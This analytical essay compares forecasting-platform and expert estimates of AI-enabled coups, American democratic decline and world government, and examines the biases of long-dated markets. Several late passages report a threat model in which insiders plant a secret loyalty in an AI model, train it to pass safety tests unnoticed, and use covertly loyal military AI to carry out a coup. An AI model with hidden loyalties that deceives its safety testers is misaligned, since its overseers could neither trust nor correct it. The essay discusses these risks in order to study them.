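### What it costs to wait

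A commenter under *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks* describes a trader who thinks an event has a 1% chance of happening when the market price is 5%. To bet against it, the trader buys a "No" share for 95 cents, which by the trader's estimate has a 99% chance of paying a dollar. If the question closes in four years, the average return is about 1% a year. A savings account would probably pay more with no risk, so the trader leaves the price at 5%.

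More generally, let p be the trader's probability, x the price of a "Yes" share in dollars, r the yearly interest rate on safe savings, and T the number of years until the question resolves. Buying "No" beats saving only if

(1 − p)/(1 − x) > (1 + r)^T

The left side is the average payout for each dollar spent, and the right side is what a dollar in the bank would grow to. For a buyer of "Yes" shares, the condition is p/x > (1 + r)^T. The table shows both limits for a trader who believes the chance is 1% and could earn 4% a year elsewhere.

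| Years to wait | Buys "No" only if "Yes" costs more than | Buys "Yes" only if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 cents | 0.96 cents |
| 4 | 15.4 cents | 0.85 cents |
| 10 | 33.1 cents | 0.68 cents |
| 25 | 62.9 cents | 0.38 cents |
| 74 | 94.6 cents | 0.05 cents |

This trader has no reason to trade on a four-year question at any price between about 0.9 and 15 cents, and almost any price could persist on a question that closes in 2100.

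The upper limit rises quickly because betting against an unlikely event ties up most of a dollar, while betting on it ties up only a few cents. A few alarmed traders can therefore set the price. Suppose 99 traders believe an event four years away has a 1% chance, one believes it has a 20% chance, and all have the same amount to spend. If bets paid out immediately, the price would settle near 1 cent. With the four-year wait, the one alarmed trader can hold the price at about 15 cents, because none of the others will bet against the event at a lower price.

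Traders can sell early if the price moves in their favor, but they need a buyer who is willing to wait in their place.

The cost of waiting affects real-money markets most. Manifold users can't put play money in a savings account, but those who want more of it still do better in markets that resolve soon. For a long time, Manifold reduced this disadvantage of slow markets by lending users play money. The formula doesn't apply to Metaculus, although Hoga and Lehmann's results suggest that a long wait distorts forecasts there through reputation. Nearly all the crowd forecasts of singletons, world government and an AI dystopia come from Manifold and Metaculus, so interest rates can explain few of these forecasts.

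Real-money platforms can reduce the problem by paying interest. Kalshi's rate fell from 4.05% to 3.25% during 2025, according to another commenter under the October post. Polymarket introduced a "holding reward" of 4% a year on the current value of shares in selected markets. Someone holding a 95-cent "No" share would get 3.8 cents a year, and someone holding a 5-cent "Yes" share would get 0.2 cents, so most of the money goes to the traders whom waiting deters most. For a trader who could earn 4% elsewhere, the reward nearly removes the gap between the two limits. But for a trader who could earn 10% elsewhere, it only lowers the four-year limit for buying "No" from 32 cents to a little over 20.

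Polymarket's reward covers thirteen events, none of them about AI. Four concern the 2028 presidential election, and the other nine are possible events before 2027, such as Vladimir Putin leaving office. It isn't clear whether the reward will continue. The company doesn't seem to have announced an end to it, but it pays the reward from its own treasury, can change the rate at any time, and has said it expects to introduce a new system.

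### What Intrade's prices were worth

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, derived the same limits and tested their effect using more than 500,000 trades in 1,787 markets on Intrade, a former real-money exchange. Events priced at 20 cents, which implies a 20% probability, happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. Prices were too close to 50 cents, and the error was larger when a market had more than 100 days left.

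Political markets were less accurate. Events priced at 20 cents, which implies a 20% chance, happened only 10.9% of the time. The length of the markets can't fully explain this, because sports markets lasted almost as long on average and prices in non-political markets were only slightly off. Page and Clemen suggest that political markets may attract more people trying to manipulate prices, but they don't test this.

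Intrade's long-term markets remained biased even though it paid interest on balances above $20,000. One possible reason is that good traders can earn more from short trades than from interest. Someone who makes 2% on each trade earns more than 10% from five quick trades, and would give that up to hold a one-year contract.

The study is least helpful for very unlikely events. Under its model, a market with a year or more to run shouldn't have prices below 5 cents or above 95 if savings earn 5%. But people did trade at those prices, and the prices were about right. Page and Clemen think the traders who remain at those prices may enjoy gambling or want to send a message. A 2% price on a future dictatorship could therefore be accurate, or it could come from a handful of people who aren't trying to make money.

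In the data, a 20-cent price in a political market corresponded to a probability of about 11%. That is a reasonable warning for a real-money question due next year, but the longest market ran for only 649 days, so nobody should use the finding to correct a forecast for 2100.

More trading might help with long questions, though the evidence is mixed. Page and Clemen found that volume did not significantly affect the bias. Asterisk's analysis of Kalshi and Polymarket found that markets with more trading were more accurate, but only among those that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample. The two results are compatible, because high volume could bring in better-informed traders without removing the cost of waiting.

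### Can markets price democratic decline?

The March 2026 post *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* argues that readers should trust experts over markets on American democracy, partly because market questions take so long to resolve. It reports that the median of nine forecasts moved by only three percentage points in five months, while political scientists' rating of American democracy fell by 14 points on a scale of 0 to 100. It attributes the difference to the long wait, play money and confusing resolution criteria.

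If a real-money market pays no interest and has four years to run, a trader has no reason to trade at 15 cents whether they believe the chance is 1% or 17%. Opinion could move within that range without changing the price, so a steady price would be poor evidence that opinion was steady.

But the March post applies this to the wrong questions. Only one of the nine, on Trump winning the 2028 election, was on a real-money platform, and it is among the events for which Polymarket introduced its holding reward. Three were on Metaculus, where nobody ties up money, and five were on Manifold. A commenter pointed out that savings accounts are irrelevant to both of those sites.

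The same commenter objected to comparing changes in probabilities with changes on a 100-point scale. The experts rated how democratic the country was at the time, while the forecasters estimated the chance of later events. A rating could fall by 14 points while the chance of a dictatorship rose from 2% to 4%. A probability should also change only when something surprising happens. If forecasters already expected the president to defy a court, their forecasts might hardly change when he did, but the experts would still have good reason to lower their rating.

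The experts' rating and the forecasts also come from different dates. The rating fell from 67 to 53 between November 2024 and April 2025, but the forecasts are from October 2025 and March 2026. By July 2026, the rating had risen to 60. Most of the nine forecasts had also become less alarming, so the experts and the crowd may not have disagreed much about the direction of change.

The starting figure for the "end of Democracy" market is disputed. If the figure in the October post is correct, the market moved by 25 points and is hard to describe as stable.

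The most serious problem is that the bias would work against the post's argument when the crowd thinks decline is unlikely. Page and Clemen found that markets overprice unlikely events. If that applied to forecasts of 3% for a civil war or 17% for the country losing its democratic rating, the true chances would be even lower. The bias would support the post's argument only where the crowd already thought decline was more likely than not, as on the V-Dem question, where the forecast chance of the US remaining a liberal democracy had dropped to 40%.

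The March post also misreports the size of the bias as "4.7 to 10.9 percentage points" for markets with more than 100 days left. At a price of 20 cents, the error was 4.7 points for all markets and 9.1 for political ones. The 10.9 is the percentage of political events at that price that happened. Both errors cover the whole sample, including prices from the last 100 days.

A better test would be to ask experts and traders for the probability of the same event on the same day, then check later who was closer. The Forecasting Research Institute has done something similar with experts and superforecasters, though on other subjects.

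### Experts and superforecasters after three years

Between June and October 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters took part in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They made individual forecasts, then refined them in teams, and the institute offered prizes for explanations that helped make other people's forecasts more accurate. For forecasts about years after 2030, it rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers, a form of reciprocal scoring.

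The two groups disagreed widely about the rest of the century. The AI forecasts below come from a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute. The others come from *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the institute's research director.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |
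| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Any catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a short period | 9% | 20% |

Karger warned in the interview that researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, so all these numbers could be too high or too low.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, published that September, reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have placed around the third percentile of participants.

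The similar totals hide opposite strengths. Experts did better on AI, although both groups underestimated it.

| AI result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
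| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four mistakes are more like one, since anyone who expected slow progress in language models would have made all of them.

Experts and superforecasters were both too optimistic about climate technology, and experts more so. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts were also less accurate than superforecasters about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. So the forecasters didn't underestimate every new technology, and expertise in a field didn't always make their forecasts more realistic.

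Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Each group's forecasts were better when the institute took their median, which gives some support for trusting crowds over individuals. But the median still didn't beat the rule that continued the trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

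A similar rule would seem very accurate on most political questions. Someone who always predicts no coup in a given country this year will nearly always be right, but will miss every coup. The crowd did roughly this just before the attack on the Capitol, when it gave the Coup-o-meter a 9% chance of reaching its danger zone.

The Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on risks by 2100, so the results can't show whether 0.38% or 3% is the better forecast of extinction from AI.

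Reciprocal scores, which measure how well forecasters predicted other people's answers, point towards a low risk of AI extinction. Hadshar reports that the top-scoring fifth of superforecasters gave it a median probability of 0.088%. Their high scores might reflect good judgement, but superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they had been discussing forecasts with for years.

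More short-term results may not bring the groups closer to agreement either. In a later project that Karger describes to Rodriguez and Harris, 22 people spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on arguments about AI risk. The worried group put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Both groups then said how events before 2030 would change their minds. Learning the answer to even the most useful question was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

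The 38 answered questions covered AI, energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. None was about a coup, an election or a country's form of government, so using them to judge forecasts of dictatorship requires extrapolating from other subjects.

### From errors about AI to errors about politics

Most forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress after the tournament. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

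As a member of the LEAP panel, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel predicted a lower score, but AI had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

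The comparison is informal, and its choice of examples could favour the view Todd had argued for in early 2025, that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030. But it includes a mistake in the other direction, a forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies that now looks too high. The same pattern had also appeared in the tournament, on questions that the institute wrote in 2022.

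Forecasters did much better on AI's effects on society. According to Todd, most of them expected no large change in economic output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. AI can improve much faster than people reorganise their work around it.

A forecast of an AI-enabled coup combines judgements about when sufficiently capable AI will exist and what people will do with it. A forecaster might give such AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2035 and a coup a 10% chance if it does, which makes the forecast 2%. If the chance of the AI arriving should have been 60%, the forecast should have been 6%. But if the chance of a coup given that AI should also have been 2% instead of 10%, the right forecast is 1.2%, lower than the original. Forecasters can discover an error in the AI estimate from test scores, but they can discover an error in the coup estimate only from political events.

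Underestimating AI therefore matters most for questions with a fixed date and no condition about AI, such as how many large economies will be authoritarian by 2040. It matters less for the questions about the world five years after AGI, which already assume the technology has arrived. It can still affect those forecasts, since someone who expected AGI in 2045 may have imagined a world with two more decades to prepare for it.

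The tournament gives a rough measure of how much the first error could explain. In a follow-up survey that Hadshar reports, superforecasters put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. Without that assumption, the same people had put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.225%. The two questions were worded slightly differently, but the answers suggest that superforecasters who became certain of AGI by 2070 would raise their forecast more than fourfold and still be below the 2% that the experts gave without assuming AGI. Most of the remaining disagreement must be about what happens once AGI exists.

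The sceptics in Karger's later project are an even clearer case. They gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important fields by 2100, about the same as the worried group. They also gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next 1,000 years, such as extinction or the loss of half of humanity, compared with the worried group's 40%. They mainly expected the harm to take much longer, and faster progress on mathematics tests wouldn't necessarily change that view.

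The slow economic effects that Todd describes partly support the sceptics' view. Productivity rises only after thousands of firms have changed how they work, and democratic decline may be similarly gradual if it depends on many officials and voters. A coup could happen sooner, because a small group with exclusive access to advanced AI might act before most of the country had adopted it. Misjudging by a few years when AI will gain certain capabilities could therefore matter a great deal for forecasts of a coup, even if forecasters are right about the economy.

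Superforecasters' poor forecasts about AI are also not a good reason to reject their political forecasts. They earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical and economic questions with short deadlines. That experience prepares them better to forecast next year's coups than the next language model, but it is little evidence that they can forecast politics once AI has changed how people seize power.

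A good record on rare events also takes many questions to establish. Suppose forecasters repeatedly say 1% when the true chance is 5%, and the events are independent. After 20 questions, there is a 74% chance that at most one event has happened, in which case their forecasts still look accurate. After 100 questions, that chance falls to about 4%. A platform could reach 100 questions by asking about coups in fifty countries every year for two years. It can ask about a world government only once a century, so a forecaster's 6% will never be supported by a record of that size on the same question.

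## How the crowd's numbers compare with researchers' estimates

Nobody has a track record of forecasting AI-enabled coups, including the researchers who study them, but they have thought in more detail than most forecasters about how such a coup would work. Some of the researchers have estimated the probability of one, usually because an interviewer asked, and others have declined to.

### The numbers researchers have given

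Tom Davidson, first author of Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, gave the clearest figure. In July 2025, the host of the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* asked him about the risk over the next 30 years. Davidson guessed "10% or something" for the United States, according to the transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence, w/ Tom Davidson*. Based on existing political trends and ignoring AI, he put the risk at around 2%.

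Davidson gave no numerical estimate for the next five years, only a scenario that couldn't be ruled out. In that scenario, AI research is automated within three years, a few people control superintelligent AI a year later, and they or the president take over the year after that. Davidson would see no risk within five years if there were no possibility of AI speeding up AI research. When the interview's host asked whether one company's chief executive could plausibly end up controlling the world, Davidson replied "A hundred percent", meaning that it was plausible, not that it was certain.

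In an August 2025 interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson again gave 10% for the United States, this time without a deadline, and called the number "very made up". Davidson thinks it fairly likely that only a few companies will develop superintelligent AI, and that their chief executives, who face few real checks, will use it to gain some extra influence. Davidson thinks it less likely that someone will then decide to do something as extreme as planting a secret loyalty in an AI model, or that such a plan will work if tried, and suggested 40% for each.

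Multiplying those two gives 16%, so the earlier steps would need a combined probability of a little over 60% for the total to be 10%. While answering, Davidson also noticed that a company chief and a president are separate routes to a coup, and that their probabilities should perhaps be added. If each route had a 10% chance, the total would be nearly 20%. This reasoning supports 20% about as well as it supports 10%, so a gap of a few points between Davidson's estimate and a crowd's means little.

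In the same answer, Davidson gave about 10% for an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power for themselves. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a different remark, that AI-enabled coups and AI takeover have "pretty similar threat models". That remark is about how the two could happen, not how likely they are.

Scott Alexander's numbers in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) are harder to use. They depend on a "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass this point will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't eliminate it, he gives a further 30% chance that humanity's potential is permanently curtailed in some other way. This could be because the AIs are partly misaligned, because they serve a regime with abhorrent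 values, or because a bioweapon or a nuclear war comes first.

The 30% applies to the remaining 80% of cases, so it adds about 24 percentage points, and dictatorship accounts for an unknown part of that. Alexander could still consistently put the chance of an AI-enabled coup above 24%, because the 30% doesn't include coups that turn out fine. Alexander expects most successful coups to turn out that way, since a secure dictator in a very rich world would have little reason to be brutal.

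The lowest estimate, about 0.3%, is for the most extreme outcome. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* reaches it by multiplying three guesses about roughly the next century: a 25% chance that technology makes it possible for a ruler to entrench their power permanently, 25% that someone tries, and 5% that they succeed. The second guess seems low, because a century with nearly 200 governments gives many chances for someone to try, but even 90% would raise the result only to about 1.1%. The economist Bryan Caplan earlier estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand.

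Others describe the danger without giving a number. In *Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours article last updated in December 2025, Rose Hadshar of Forethought calls the probability "high enough to be very concerning" but says the outcome is far from guaranteed. *AGI and World Government*, also from Forethought, considers it "worth taking pretty seriously" that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government. The LessWrong post aims to map the problem and gives no forecast. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, surveyed 350 experts, who named democratic backsliding and AI companies' power over their regulators among their top concerns. None of this can go in a table of probabilities, because people can worry a lot about something they think has a 2% chance of happening.

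### The estimates side by side

Rows that share a letter are close enough to compare.

| Pair | Event | Estimate | Horizon | Condition | Who answered | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | AI-enabled coup in the US | 10% | About 2055 | None | Davidson | July 2025 |
| – | The same risk from political trends alone | About 2% | About 2055 | AI ignored | Davidson | July 2025 |
| C | Stable totalitarianism | 0.3% | About a century | None | 80,000 Hours | Undated |
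| – | Humanity's potential permanently curtailed | 30% | None given | The first AIs past the point of no return don't eliminate humanity | Alexander | 2026 |
| A | Four or more of the ten largest economies authoritarian | 25% | 2040 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute panel | May–June 2026 |
| B | The US becomes a dictatorship | 26% | 2100 | None | 14 Manifold traders | November 2025 |
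| C | One government over 80% of people and the economy | 7% | 2100 | None | 147 Metaculus forecasters | September 2025 |
| – | One AI system produces over half of world output | 33% | Five years after transformative AI | Transformative AI arrives, on the natural reading | 59 Metaculus forecasters | November 2025 |
| – | One AI company dominates the world economy | 6% | Five years after AGI | AGI arrives without extinction | 70 Metaculus forecasters | November 2025 |
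| – | AI-Dystopia | 25% | 2050 | None | 230 Metaculus forecasters | 2025 |
| – | Coup attempt by members of the Trump administration | 38% | January 2029 | None | 15 Manifold traders | April 2026 |

The 38% is the highest number in the table, but that question would resolve Yes even for a failed plot by one official, whereas Davidson's estimate is for a successful coup. None of the researchers' numbers corresponds to the two forecasts about economic dominance. A company could dominate the economy without overthrowing anyone, and seizing the American government wouldn't require control of half of world output.

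Alexander's 30% and the crowd's 25% for AI-Dystopia cover different outcomes, so their similarity is a coincidence. Alexander's category includes nuclear war and leaves out dictatorships that turn out well. AI-Dystopia includes mass unemployment and entrenched inequality, which Alexander estimates separately, giving a 20% chance of an AI-related underclass that lasts more than a generation.

### Davidson's 10% on the panel's terms

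In pair A, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a much higher probability than Davidson, 25% by 2040 against 10% by 2055. But the panel was forecasting for eight democracies and assuming rapid AI progress, while Davidson was estimating for one country and assuming nothing about AI.

For the count to reach four, two of the eight democracies have to become authoritarian. If each had the same independent risk, that risk would have to be about 12% to give a 25% chance of two or more. A 12% risk would also give a 6% chance of three or more, close to the panel's 5%, so the assumption of equal, independent risks fits both published figures. If democracies only became authoritarian in groups, the average risk per country could be as low as 7%.

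The next step is to put Davidson's figure on the panel's condition. Suppose that an AI-enabled coup can't happen before AGI, that the danger lasts for ten years after AGI arrives, and that it is equally large whenever that is. Davidson does expect the danger to pass, because AI systems throughout the government and the army could eventually be built to preserve the balance of power. Ignoring AGI that arrives too late for the full ten years to fit in before 2055, the estimate breaks down as

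10% = P(AGI by 2045) × P(coup within ten years of AGI)

If AGI arrives in 2030, as the panel's condition roughly requires, those ten years end in 2040, the panel's horizon. So the last term is the one to compare with the panel's 12%.

| When AGI arrives | Calculation | Davidson's figure, restated | Gap from the panel's 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly by 2045 | 10% ÷ 1 | 10% | 2 points lower |
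| 75% chance by 2045 | 10% ÷ 0.75 | 13% | 1 point higher |

The second row uses Alexander's dates for AGI, which are 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The adjustments reduce the apparent gap from 15 percentage points to one or two, which is less than the uncertainty in Davidson's reasoning. Most of the reduction comes from the first step, which goes from eight countries to one. AGI dates would matter more to someone who doubted that AGI was near. A researcher who gave AGI only a 40% chance by 2045 and still estimated the overall risk at 10% would have to put the risk after AGI at 25%.

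The two estimates still cover different events. Davidson counts gradual takeovers by a head of state, such as Venezuela's, which are closer to an EIU downgrade than the word "coup" suggests. The panel counts authoritarian rule whether or not AI caused it, which should make its number higher. But AGI by 2030 would leave little time to prepare, so Davidson might well put the risk above 13% if AGI came that soon.

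### Where the crowd is higher

Pair B compares Davidson with the Manifold traders who put an American dictatorship by 2100 at 26%. If the yearly risk is constant, their price implies about 11.5% over 30 years, almost the same as Davidson's 10%. If they share Davidson's view that the danger will pass, most of the 26% falls before 2055, and they are much more pessimistic than Davidson. The market has 14 traders, and a peaceful constitutional convention could satisfy its checklist for a dictatorship, so the price can't show which is right.

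The difference is larger in pair C. Metaculus forecasters give a world government a 7% chance, more than twenty times the 0.3% that 80,000 Hours gives stable totalitarianism. The two estimates are compatible if most world governments would be tolerable or temporary. For example, if half would be totalitarian and a tenth of those could make their rule permanent, a 7% chance of world government would imply a 0.35% chance of a permanent totalitarian one. But the 80,000 Hours estimate is broader in one respect, because it also includes regimes that dominate only a substantial part of the world.

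A forecaster who expects AI to make tyranny durable would reject the one-in-ten figure. In an interview recorded in December 2025, Hadshar gave Qureshi two reasons why concentrated power might last longer than in the past. First, rivals defeated Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union, but a single global power would have no rivals. Second, if several powers remained, AI might enforce a deal between them forever. 80,000 Hours accepts that AI could outlive a dictator and keep pursuing the same goals, but expects the rest of the world to resist before anyone gets that far.

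### Why crowds and researchers might still disagree

Hadshar's article and the crowd may disagree less than they appear to, because the article describes the risk in words and the crowd gives a number. The crowd's 6% chance of one AI company dominating the world economy could be "high enough to be very concerning". Forethought also thinks a private company is less likely than a government-led project to become a world government, because its own government could watch it and step in. The crowd likewise gives a dominant company a much lower probability than a dominant AI system.

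Researchers may also give higher numbers because people choose to study dangers they already think likely. The field is small enough for one outlook to dominate it. The LessWrong post counts perhaps a dozen people working full-time on extreme power concentration, and Hadshar counts a few dozen in all. The best evidence that this self-selection affects estimates comes from related work on human extinction from AI, in which McCaslin and colleagues found that worried experts gave far higher probabilities than sceptical superforecasters.

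But people also choose a subject because the stakes are high and few others work on it. 80,000 Hours recommends work on stable totalitarianism to some readers despite putting its probability at 0.3%, and Davidson considers AI-enabled coups no more likely than AI takeover. These choices also can't explain disagreements about how a coup would work. Alexander finds a coup by a company hard to believe because the chief executive, members of the safety team and security staff would all have to conspire, and compares it to a hospital chief getting doctors to kill political enemies. Davidson had suggested on AXRP that fewer people might be enough. Staff who planted a secret loyalty in a model could train it to pass the safety team's tests without the team's knowledge, provided they could see the tests.

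How many people would have to keep the secret is a factual question. Companies could reduce the risk by keeping those two teams' work separate. Alexander finds the government version scarier, and Davidson also sees a reason to, because a president could deploy loyal AI openly and claim the legal right to do so.

Crowds may rely too heavily on the past. Hadshar writes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. The LessWrong post cites the political scientist Adam Przeworski's finding that no democracy richer than Argentina was in 1975 has ever fallen, though its author thinks Turkey may now be an exception. A forecaster who started from that record would put the chance of an American coup close to zero.

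Davidson starts from much the same record, which is why the figure without AI is only 2%. The other eight percentage points depend on AI removing the need for many people to cooperate, which has protected rich democracies. Citing Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, Davidson describes a coup as a contest over expectations, in which soldiers side with whoever they think will win. A coup could therefore succeed if a tenth of a military's AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotters and the rest did nothing during the crisis. This can't be checked against past coups, because no army has yet depended on such systems.

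Forecasters still have good reason to start from base rates, since few of them beat simple rules in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Base rates may explain the low forecasts for a world government, which has never existed. But the crowd doesn't seem to follow them for the United States, where Manifold's 26% implies a yearly risk about six times that implied by Davidson's 2%.

The narrow wording of the forecasting questions explains more of the difference, because it can exclude futures like the one Hadshar describes in an interview with 80,000 Hours. In that future, America still holds elections, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates, with help from AI systems that favour the technology companies running them. Few people have jobs, and voters back whoever offers the best handouts. A handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people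 believe.

Almost every crowd question in the table could resolve No in that world. Nobody has staged a coup, no single company has to dominate the economy, and the Constitution and Congress are still in place. EIU's analysts might lower the country's score for how its government functions, but the country would be far from an authoritarian rating while elections remained competitive. The exception is AI-Dystopia, which the crowd puts at 25%, one of its highest forecasts.

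Wording can't explain a gap with Davidson, though, because his 10% is for a coup. And if power can become concentrated without any event that an outsider could check, nobody will be able to tell whether the researchers' estimate of "high enough to be very concerning" was right.

The last explanation is that forecasters lower their numbers because a successful tyrant could stop the question from resolving correctly. Some traders have said they consider this, and a company that dominated the world economy could easily put pressure on Metaculus. But if the crowd believed 10% and forecast 6% for this reason, forecasters would have to care only about their scores and expect the question to resolve Yes in just 57% of the cases where it should. The explanation also doesn't fit well with the crowd's 25% for AI-Dystopia, where Metaculus' administrators would have to judge the regime they lived under.

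Researchers aren't scored on estimates they give in interviews. Davidson, who called his 10% figure made up, loses nothing if it turns out to be far too high or too low. The Forecasting Research Institute could tell some of these explanations apart by asking its panel Davidson's question word for word, and asking Davidson and other researchers to forecast the number of authoritarian economies, as the panel did. Any remaining gap couldn't be due to wording. If the institute scored only half of each group, it could also see how much scoring affects the answers.
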